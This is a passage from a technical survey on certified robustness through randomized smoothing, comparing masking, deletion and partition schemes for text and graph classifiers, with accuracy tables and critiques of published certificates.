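Most of these accuracy losses are small, given that the noise removes at least four fifths of the words. Film reviews are the clear exception. Deletion at 90% lowers accuracy by 5.2 points on the reviews and 0.2 on the emails, although reviews and emails are almost exactly the same length. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, since there were ten times as many reviews as emails to train on.

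The likely reason is redundancy, as with the word features of Cora-ML. Noise at 90% hides a single decisive word in 90% of copies, but if a text has 40 such words, it hides all of them in only 1.5% of copies. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single word such as "not", while fake news detection typically relies on features of the whole text.

Sentences in SST-2 are short (more than half have at most 20 words), and their labels depend on single words. Zeng and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.4% at 30% masking, 89.3% at 50%, 83.3% at 70% and 81.4% at 80%, compared with about 94% for an ordinary RoBERTa. At 90% they could not train a useful model, and accuracy was 49.6%. They note that a single decisive word is visible in most copies only if the masking rate is below 50%. Certifying even one replacement requires a rate above 50%, so the vote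 has to be correct even though most copies lack that word.

Longer texts help only if they contain more useful evidence. Zeng and colleagues observe that longer news items generally contain more topic words, but longer sentences in SST-2 do not contain many more sentiment words. Huang and colleagues split their test sets into quarters by length. On AG-News, deletion at 90% lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for the shortest quarter, which averaged 27 words, and by 2.4 to 2.8 points for the others. On IMDB, extra length did not help. Masking at the same rate lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for the shortest quarter and 7.6 for the longest.

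Very high deletion rates can leave too little text to classify. When Huang and colleagues deleted 99% of the words, accuracy on AG-News fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics. At that rate, an average AG-News item keeps 0.4 words, and about two thirds of the copies are empty. Accuracy was 68% on IMDB and 84% to 87% on the other three datasets, where copies keep two to four words on average.

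The rate itself can also limit the certified radius. On both Spam-assassin and LUN, the median certified radius was three at 80% deletion and six at 90%, the largest that these rates can certify. It rose to ten at 95%.

### Masking or deletion

Masking is more accurate than deletion on AG-News at all three rates in the table, although Huang and colleagues say in their appendix that it leads only at rates above 90%. Masking preserves the text's length and the position of each visible word, which matters more when few words remain. In the shortest quarter of AG-News texts, masking at 90% lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 for deletion.

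On longer texts, deletion is usually better. Huang and colleagues suspect that large numbers of mask symbols confuse the base classifier. At a 95% rate, masking turns an average film review into about 12 words scattered among 219 masks. Accuracy on IMDB at this rate fell to exactly 50% with masking, no better than guessing between two labels, while deletion still reached 85.6%. Removing the mask symbols from a masked copy produces a deleted copy, so the masked copies contain the necessary information and the training must have failed. A defender who sees such a drop can remove the masks before classification, and the certificate will remain valid because this step only changes the base classifier.

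On SatNews, deletion at 50% to 80% gave accuracy 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than the ordinary model's. The paper attributes the gain to smoothed classifiers in general, but in its table masking scores below the ordinary model at every rate. One possible reason for the gain is that RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens, so it may miss the end of a long article, while a shortened copy fits. The film reviews offer some support, since deletion at 90% lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points in the longest quarter, which averages 461 words, but by about six in the other three. The gain might disappear in a fair test, where the ordinary model had a way to read the whole text.

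The radii of the two methods are not directly comparable, because five edits can produce many more attacked texts than five replacements. Huang and colleagues therefore also count the texts that each certificate covers. On SatNews, deletion covered up to ten billion times as many texts at the same certified accuracy. Deletion is also faster, because its copies are short. Certifying one film review at a 90% rate took 3.3 seconds with deletion and 13.3 seconds with masking.

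### Separate noise for each structural change

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different noise distribution for each operation. It treats each attack as a change to the word embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words), a change to their order, or both.

| Attack | Type of perturbation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Feature | Random synonyms from a staircase-shaped distribution, with closer ones more likely |
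| Reordering words | Structural | Random reordering, with all orders equally likely |
| Inserting words | Structural | Random reordering, plus Gaussian noise on the embeddings |
| Deleting words | Structural | Random reordering, plus setting each embedding to zero with a fixed probability |

Structural attacks can substantially reduce the accuracy of ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues cite an average accuracy loss of 15.4% for BERT when an attacker reorders words, and report an average reduction of 51.8% from an attack that deletes them. Their method reached an average certified accuracy of 81.7% in tests with two types of model on news, product reviews and film reviews. That figure averages over different attacks, so it can't show which operation reduces accuracy most and is little help in choosing a noise level.

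Huang and colleagues dispute how much the insertion and deletion certificates cover. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 40-word text that fills the model's whole input, the other 39 words each move forward one place and the empty slot moves 39 places to the end, for a total movement of 78. With the random reordering that Zhang and colleagues use, the certificate can cover a total movement of at most 40, even if the base classifier gives every copy the same label. It therefore can't guarantee safety against deleting an arbitrary word, and the same holds for any text of more than two words that fills the input. The certificate can still cover a deletion near the end, where few words move. Deletion noise is the better choice for a defender who needs protection against insertions or deletions at any position.

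### Why attack tests can favour light noise

Choosing the masking rate by accuracy under attack can give a very different answer from choosing it by the certificate. On AG-News, Zeng and colleagues found that a classifier with 5% masking kept 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, while one with 90% masking kept 51.9%. But the attack finds weak words by measuring changes in the classifier's output, and a vote among lightly masked copies is so close to unanimous that replacing one word hardly changes it. When they summed the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack fell to 13.2% at 5% masking and 47.3% at 90%. With synonym noise, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 26.1%.

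*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) similarly attributes most of the apparent robustness of random masking to the way it obstructs the attack. Its randomly masked model became more vulnerable as the number of masked copies increased from one. The paper's alternative uses the model's gradients to choose which words to mask. The masking bound does not apply to this method, because the bound requires the choice of words to be independent of the text.

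Time limits can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, every run of Clare, an attack that can insert and replace words, hit the limit against both masking and deletion, so accuracy under attack was the same as clean accuracy. The other attacks are more informative. TextFooler reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on SatNews to 50.7%, while the smoothed classifiers kept 80.7% with 90% masking and 83.5% with 90% deletion.

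### Large language models without noise training

All the accuracy losses above come from base classifiers trained on noisy texts. A defender who reaches a large language model only through a paid interface often can't train it. *CluCERT* tests this case by prompting the model to classify each copy. It compares plain masking with two methods that fill the gaps before classification. SelfDenoise has a language model choose the missing words, while CluCERT uses synonyms and then discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group.

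With Vicuna, an open model with seven billion parameters, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 84.2% with masking, 90.4% with SelfDenoise and 91.0% with CluCERT. On AG-News, the figures were 82.3%, 84.1% and 84.3%. Filling the gaps helped much more on the sentiment task. The comparison does not include Vicuna's accuracy without noise, so the accuracy cost is unknown. Vicuna and ChatGPT-3.5, which the paper uses for its certificates, are several generations old, and newer models may lose less accuracy when words are missing.

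With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius rose from 1.24 words with masking to 1.58 with CluCERT on SST-2, and from 2.78 to 3.51 on AG-News. These radii are not strict guarantees. The CluCERT paper, like that of Zeng and colleagues, replaces the unknown factor in the bound with the top-class probability. Its proof also assumes that two texts give the same copy whenever the mask hides every word on which they differ. But the method fills the hidden positions with synonyms, which depend on the original words, so the copies can differ. Finally, the method first uses a language model to select the most important words and certifies only the shortened text. An attacker who changes the full text may also change which words are selected.

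*CluCERT* also certifies answers to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with an average radius of 1.16 words compared with 0.80 for masking. A larger radius is probably not desirable here. Replacing "three apples" with "four apples" changes the correct answer, so a classifier certified to return the old answer is guaranteed to be wrong. The same is true of short reviews, where replacing "love" with "hate" should change the label. For such tasks, a certificate restricted to synonyms makes more sense than one for arbitrary replacements, even though it depends on a known table of synonyms.

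### A worked choice for a short and a long text

Suppose the short texts are 40-word news items and the attacker can replace two words in each. The long texts are 385-word articles, and the attacker can make eight edits of any kind in each. Masking suits the short texts, and deletion suits the long ones. The table combines the strict thresholds with the accuracy losses that Huang and colleagues measured on AG-News and SatNews.

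| Text | Noise | Words left | Top-class probability needed | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% masking | 8 | 0.864 | 0.9 |
| Short | 90% masking | 4 | 0.692 | 2.4 |
| Short | 95% masking | 2 | 0.599 | 6.0 |
| Long | 90% deletion | 39 | impossible | 1.0 |
| Long | 95% deletion | 19 | 0.837 | 2.2 |
| Long | 99% deletion | 4 | 0.577 | 8.4 |

For the short texts, raising the masking rate from 80% to 90% lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points but more than doubles the share of copies that the base classifier may get wrong, from 14% to 31%. Raising it to 95% lowers accuracy by a further 3.6 points and increases that share only to 40%. The sweep should start at 90% and include 80% and 85%, since either of these could have higher certified accuracy if the base classifier is consistent enough. If the attacker might also insert words, deletion at the same rates is worth using because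 it covers insertions, has almost the same thresholds and lowers accuracy on AG-News by only about 0.6 or 0.7 points more than masking.

The long texts need a deletion rate above 91.7%, because a rate of 90% can certify at most six edits. At 95%, the median certified radius on SatNews was eight, so at least half of the articles would meet the eight-edit budget. The sweep should also include 93% and 97%, but 99% is hard to justify because it loses four times as much accuracy as 95%.

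These choices would work poorly for sentiment classification. On IMDB, deletion at 95% lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and gives a median radius of three edits. Even at 99%, where accuracy is down to 68%, the median is only six. On sentences like those in SST-2, covering one arbitrary replacement takes a masking rate of perhaps 60% or 70%, which lowers accuracy by about ten points. A defender could use synonym noise and accept its narrower guarantee, or decide that no certificate for arbitrary words is worth the lost accuracy. If a collection mixes short and long texts, accuracy and certified radius should be measured separately for each length, because a single rate will leave almost nothing to classify in the shortest texts.

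## Restricting or restructuring the noise to keep accuracy

Most of the methods so far apply noise in the same way to every entry of a matrix or every word of a text, because the attacker might change any of them. A defender who can rule out some attacks can leave more of the input intact. Wang and colleagues did this by adding noise only to the target node's own links, which narrowed the guarantee. The methods in this section make similar trade-offs.

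### Different noise in different regions

The certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues works for any fixed division of the entries into groups, each with its own noise probabilities and its own certified radii. On a social network, a defender could use light noise on links between long-standing accounts and heavy noise on links involving new ones.

Suppose the noise adds no false links, and deletes links between old accounts with probability 0.6 and all others with probability 0.85. The certificate then covers a inserted links between old accounts and b elsewhere if:

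p × 0.6^a × 0.85^b > 0.5

Certifying three insertions that involve new accounts requires a top-class probability p above 0.814. Certifying one such insertion and one between old accounts requires p above 0.98, and two insertions between old accounts are impossible to certify. The lighter noise is therefore useful only if the defender has good reason to think old accounts are hard to take over. If the attacker can use the whole budget in either region, the region with the lighter noise limits the guarantee.

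The division must also be based on something the attacker can't change, such as the account age in the defender's own records. If it depended on how many links a node has, an attacker could move a node into another region by inserting a link, which would change the noise on the node's other links. The calculation assumes that the attack doesn't change this noise.

Bojchevski and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes more complex as regions are added. With up to three additions and two deletions in each region, the calculation involves six groups of noisy copies for one region, 1,296 for four and about 60 million for ten. They give no accuracy figures for regions within a graph.

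### Noise on randomly chosen nodes

Hierarchical smoothing, the method of Scholten and colleagues, adds noise only to a random set of nodes, which it redraws for every noisy copy. The upper of its two levels selects each node independently with selection probability s. The lower level applies the usual noise to the selected nodes, flipping their features with probabilities p+ and p-, and leaves the features of all other nodes unchanged. An extra column in the feature matrix records which nodes were selected, and the base classifier can use it.

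The attacker may change the features of at most r nodes. If even one of these nodes is not selected, the copy keeps that node's features unchanged, so the original and the attacked graph can't both produce that copy. All r nodes are selected with probability s^r, so the other copies of the original graph have total probability 1 − s^r. The worst-case classifier gives all of these other copies the winning label, because the attacked graph never produces them. Only the rest of the top-class probability goes into the ordinary certificate.

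If the noise adds no false words and the attacker only deletes words, the result is short. The label is safe against r_d deletions spread over r nodes if:

(s^r - 0.5) × (p-)^r_d > 1 - p

With noise on every node, s is 1 and this becomes the deletion condition from the section on certified radius. A lower s makes the condition stricter, so the method can help only if the intact nodes make the base classifier more consistent or allow heavier deletion on the selected nodes. The table shows the second possibility for an attacker who deletes 40 words from one Cora-ML paper. Its counts of intact papers are out of a node and six neighbours.

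| Papers with noise | p- | Words left in a paper with noise, of 51 | Intact papers, of 7 | Top-class probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 6.1 | 0 | 0.997 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.936 |
| 81% | 0.95 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.960 |
| 81% | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.793 |

In the last row, the selected papers lose nearly all their words, but at least one of the seven papers is still complete in 77% of copies. Noise on every node would have to delete almost all the words in the graph to reach a similar threshold.

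The guarantee no longer covers changes spread over many nodes. With r = 1, it covers 40 words deleted from one paper but not one word deleted from each of two papers. The selection probability s also limits r for any classifier, because s^r has to exceed one half. At s = 0.81, one of the values Scholten and colleagues found to work well on Cora-ML, r can be at most three. The method has no benefit against an attacker who can change every node, because s then has to be 1.

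Scholten and colleagues compared hierarchical smoothing with adding noise to every node and with removing all the features of random nodes. They tried 1,000 random settings of each method on smoothed GATs, with five splits per setting and test nodes kept out of training. Removing all features lowered clean accuracy more than adding noise to every node did, but gave higher certified accuracy. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy, especially when the attacker changed many words on few nodes.

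They plot clean accuracy against certified accuracy, alongside the 80% accuracy (give or take 2 points) of a GAT without noise. The plotted frontiers join the best of the 1,000 settings, so a defender who tries a handful and picks one on validation data should expect somewhat worse results. They test the method only on node features but say it could in principle handle edges too.

### Intercepting messages from attacked nodes

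A certificate for a few words is little help against attackers who control whole nodes and can rewrite all their features. The mean deletion radius of 18.66 words reported earlier for Cora-ML is less than 1% of the 2,879 entries in one node's feature row. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) certifies against these attackers by using knowledge of the network.

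Each layer passes information (a message) from every node to its neighbours, so two layers carry an attacker's features at most two steps. The noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks all the features of each node with probability p_a. An attacked node can affect the target only if the node is unmasked and at least one route to the target keeps all its edges. The chance of this is:

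(1 - p_a) × [1 - product over all routes of (1 - (1 - p_d)^length)]

The certificate assumes the attacker decides the label of every copy in which any such message arrives. With two labels, the prediction is safe if the top-class probability minus the probability that at least one such message arrives is above 0.5. The values below are for p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, one of the published settings, with a single route from each attacked node.

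| Attacked node | Chance that its message arrives | Most nodes of this kind the certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 20.6% | 1 |
| Direct neighbour | 14.2% | 4 |
| Two steps away | 9.8% | 6 |

If the attacker controls two nodes that are both two steps away, at least one message arrives in 18.7% of copies, so the top-class probability has to exceed 0.687. Unlike the certificates for flipped entries, this one accounts for distance, and it requires much less sampling. Scholten and colleagues found that the results stopped improving after about 2,000 copies, which took 17 seconds on Cora-ML, because by then the noise settings, rather than the sample size, limit the radius.

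Masking this heavy also removes a lot of legitimate information. In about a third of copies, a target with six neighbours gets no features from itself or any neighbour. The paper reduces this problem with a skip-connection, which sends the target's unmasked features through the network separately, without edges, and adds the result to the output. A smoothed GAT with the skip-connection reached 79% clean accuracy on Cora-ML at the setting above, and 80% with p_a lowered to 0.71. The GAT without noise in the hierarchical smoothing experiments, which used the same kind of split, also reached about 80%, so the loss of accuracy appears to be very small.

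However, that figure comes with a weaker guarantee, which covers only attacks on other nodes. An attacker who can edit the target node's own features bypasses the noise through the skip-connection. This limit may be acceptable when a bank classifies its own verified customers, but not when the task is to detect accounts with falsified details.

The certificate also assumes that the defender knows the edges. An attacker who can insert edges can open new routes to the target, and the calculation doesn't limit how many. The paper also tests thinning out the graph before classification. Reducing 15,962 directed edges to 14,606 left clean accuracy at 80% and certified significantly more nodes against attacks from two steps away. But the guarantee then also assumes that the attacker acts after the thinning and can't influence which edges are removed.

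In the paper's experiments, combining edge deletion with masking worked best against attacks from two steps away on Cora-ML and Citeseer, while edge deletion alone worked best on PubMed. Networks trained with a masking probability 0.1 lower than the one used for voting gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness. The certificate depends only on the noise during voting, so the training noise can be tuned freely. Although the earlier advice was to train each base classifier with exactly the noise it will face, slightly lighter training noise is also worth trying.

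### Deleting nodes to remove fake accounts

An attacker who can't edit existing accounts or links may still be able to create new ones. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) study this kind of attack in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, where the attacker injects up to a given number of nodes, each with any features and a limited number of edges. With ten injected nodes of five edges each, ordinary deletion noise has to remove all 50 edges in more than half the copies, which requires a deletion probability above 0.986.

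The paper's noise deletes edges with probability p_e and also deletes whole nodes, along with all their edges, with probability p_n. Deleting an injected node removes its five edges at once. For m injected nodes with t edges each, the chance that none of them stays connected is:

[p_n + (1 - p_n) × (p_e + p_n - p_e × p_n)^t]^m

With p_e = 0.8 and p_n = 0.9, this chance is about 91% for the ten nodes. With two labels, the certificate holds if the top-class probability times this chance exceeds 0.5, so a top-class probability of 0.55 is enough. The guarantee does not cover changes to the edges or features of existing nodes.

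For attacks at test time on Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues report 73.5% clean accuracy and 72.9% certified accuracy against ten injected nodes. Edge deletion alone gave 80.9% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. (Each figure is the best across all settings tried, so a method's two figures may come from different settings.) The small gap between clean and certified accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a deleted node keeps its features and loses only its edges. When p_n is above 0.5, most copies isolate the target, so its features alone decide the vote, as with heavy edge deletion. The paper's useful settings have p_n above 0.7, so the smoothed classifier ignores the edges of every node.

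A defender could get the same labels without sampling by running the trained network once with all edges removed, and no number of injected nodes could change them. The network may still be better than an ordinary features-only model, because it saw some edges during training. Lai and colleagues treat a graph classifier as meaningful only if it beats a features-only model, and report only settings where it does.

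Nodes injected before training can also affect what the network learns, so the method trains a new network on each of 1,000 noisy graphs and takes a vote among them. One variant, node-aware-include, counts every network's vote, even if the target node is isolated in that network's graph. The other, node-aware-exclude, counts a vote only if the target still has an edge. These are the results on Cora-ML.

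| Method | p_e | p_n | Clean accuracy | Certified for 10 injected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | none | none | 81.6% | none |
| Include | 0.1 | 0.7 | 81.4% | 0% |
| Include | 0.8 | 0.9 | 57.1% | 31.1% |
| Exclude | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.4% | 53.3% |

The lighter setting loses almost no accuracy but can't certify robustness to more than two injected nodes. It was still more accurate than the ordinary GCN under an actual attack with 50 injected nodes, at 80.8% compared with 76.4%.

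The heavier setting lowered accuracy by 24.5 points because it leaves very little data for training. An edge remains only if the noise removes neither the edge nor either of the nodes it connects, so about 17 of the graph's 8,416 edges are left. Training leaves out isolated nodes, so each network learns from at most about 34 papers, of which only about four have labels. On Citeseer, the same setting lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 70.0% to 67.5%.

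The exclude variant looks like the best compromise, but its certified figures need checking. With the printed probabilities, the paper's formula can certify robustness to at most 18 injected nodes with five edges each, yet the paper lists a certified accuracy of 42.9% for 20 nodes and 30.0% for 30. Either the probabilities or the certified figures must be wrong. This variant also assumes that the attacker adds no more edges to a node than it already has, so a node with two edges is not protected against three fake neighbours. This is a serious gap in a graph where most nodes have few edges.

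### Splitting the graph instead of adding noise

Partition voting replaces random noise with a fixed rule that divides the edges into k groups. It trains one network on each group and returns the most common label. Each edge belongs to one group, so an attacker who adds or deletes an edge before training can affect only one network. Changing one vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so the label is safe against a number of edge changes equal to about half that lead. If 60 of 80 networks choose one label and the other 20 all choose another, the prediction is safe against 19 or 20 edge changes, depending on how ties are broken.

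This guarantee involves no sampling, so it is certain rather than 99% likely. It depends on the rule that assigns edges to groups. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each edge according to the features of the two nodes it joins. An attacker who can change features can therefore move many edges between groups at once, and the guarantee does not cover this attack.

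The number of groups, k, acts as the noise level. No vote can be safe against more than k/2 changes, so a larger k allows larger radii, but each network then receives only one in k edges. With 50 groups, that is 2% of the edges, the same as under 98% deletion noise. The table shows the effect for a GCN on Cora-ML.

| Groups of edges | Edges per node in each group | Upper limit on certified changes | Clean accuracy |
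|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0 | 78.8% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 25 | close to a features-only network |
| 800 | 0.007 | 400 | below a features-only network |

No number of edge changes can affect a features-only network's predictions, so plain partition voting is pointless at the larger settings. Gosch and colleagues make the same objection to a partition certificate that Li, Pang and colleagues published in 2025. That certificate's certified accuracy against edge changes is lower than a features-only network's.

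Splitting the training labels causes a similar loss of accuracy. If the attacker changes labels instead of edges, each network can keep the whole graph but gets only a share of the labels. With 80 groups, each network has about ten labels for seven classes, and clean accuracy drops to around 40%. Partition voting works better for images because image datasets have more labels. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 labelled training images, enough for 50 in each of 1,000 groups.

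Gosch and colleagues recover much of the accuracy by filling in the edges or labels that the split removes. Within each group, a first network predicts the labels, the method adds edges between nodes that probably share a label, and a second network trains on the denser graph. When the labels are split, the method adds predicted labels instead of edges. The guarantee stays valid because the groups never exchange information. Clean accuracy rises to around 76% with split edges, 80% with split labels and 67% with both. The method relies on neighbours usually having the same label, and adding edges takes too much computation on very large graphs.

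The real edges may contribute little to the gain from splitting edges. With 800 groups, each network starts with only about ten real edges, and nearly all the edges it trains on are predicted from features and labels. The features-only network in the comparison has no predicted edges. A fairer test would give it predicted edges but no real ones, since it would still be immune to edge changes. If its accuracy were then about the same as with split edges, partitioning the real edges would have no accuracy benefit.

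The same vote can protect against edge changes at test time, using one trained network to classify each group of edges separately. However, small graphs have few edges to divide. Splitting a molecule with 20 bonds into four groups leaves five bonds in each, and the vote can protect against at most two changes.

### Attackers, settings and accuracy

The guarantees below cover different attackers, so the accuracy figures do not show which method is best. All of them are for Cora-ML.

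| Method | Attacker assumed | Setting to tune | Measured clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-dependent noise | Changes a limited number of entries in each region | p+ and p- for each region | No figure for regions within a graph |
| Hierarchical smoothing | Changes some features on a few nodes | Selection probability, p+ and p- | Plotted only; 80% without noise |
| Message interception | Rewrites all features of a few nodes, but not the target; can't add edges | Masking and edge deletion probabilities | 79% to 80% |
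| Node-aware bi-smoothing, include variant | Injects nodes with few edges before training | Node and edge deletion probabilities | 57.1% to 81.4%; 81.6% without noise |
| Partition voting with predicted edges | Adds or deletes edges before training | Number of groups | Around 76%; 78.8% without partitioning |
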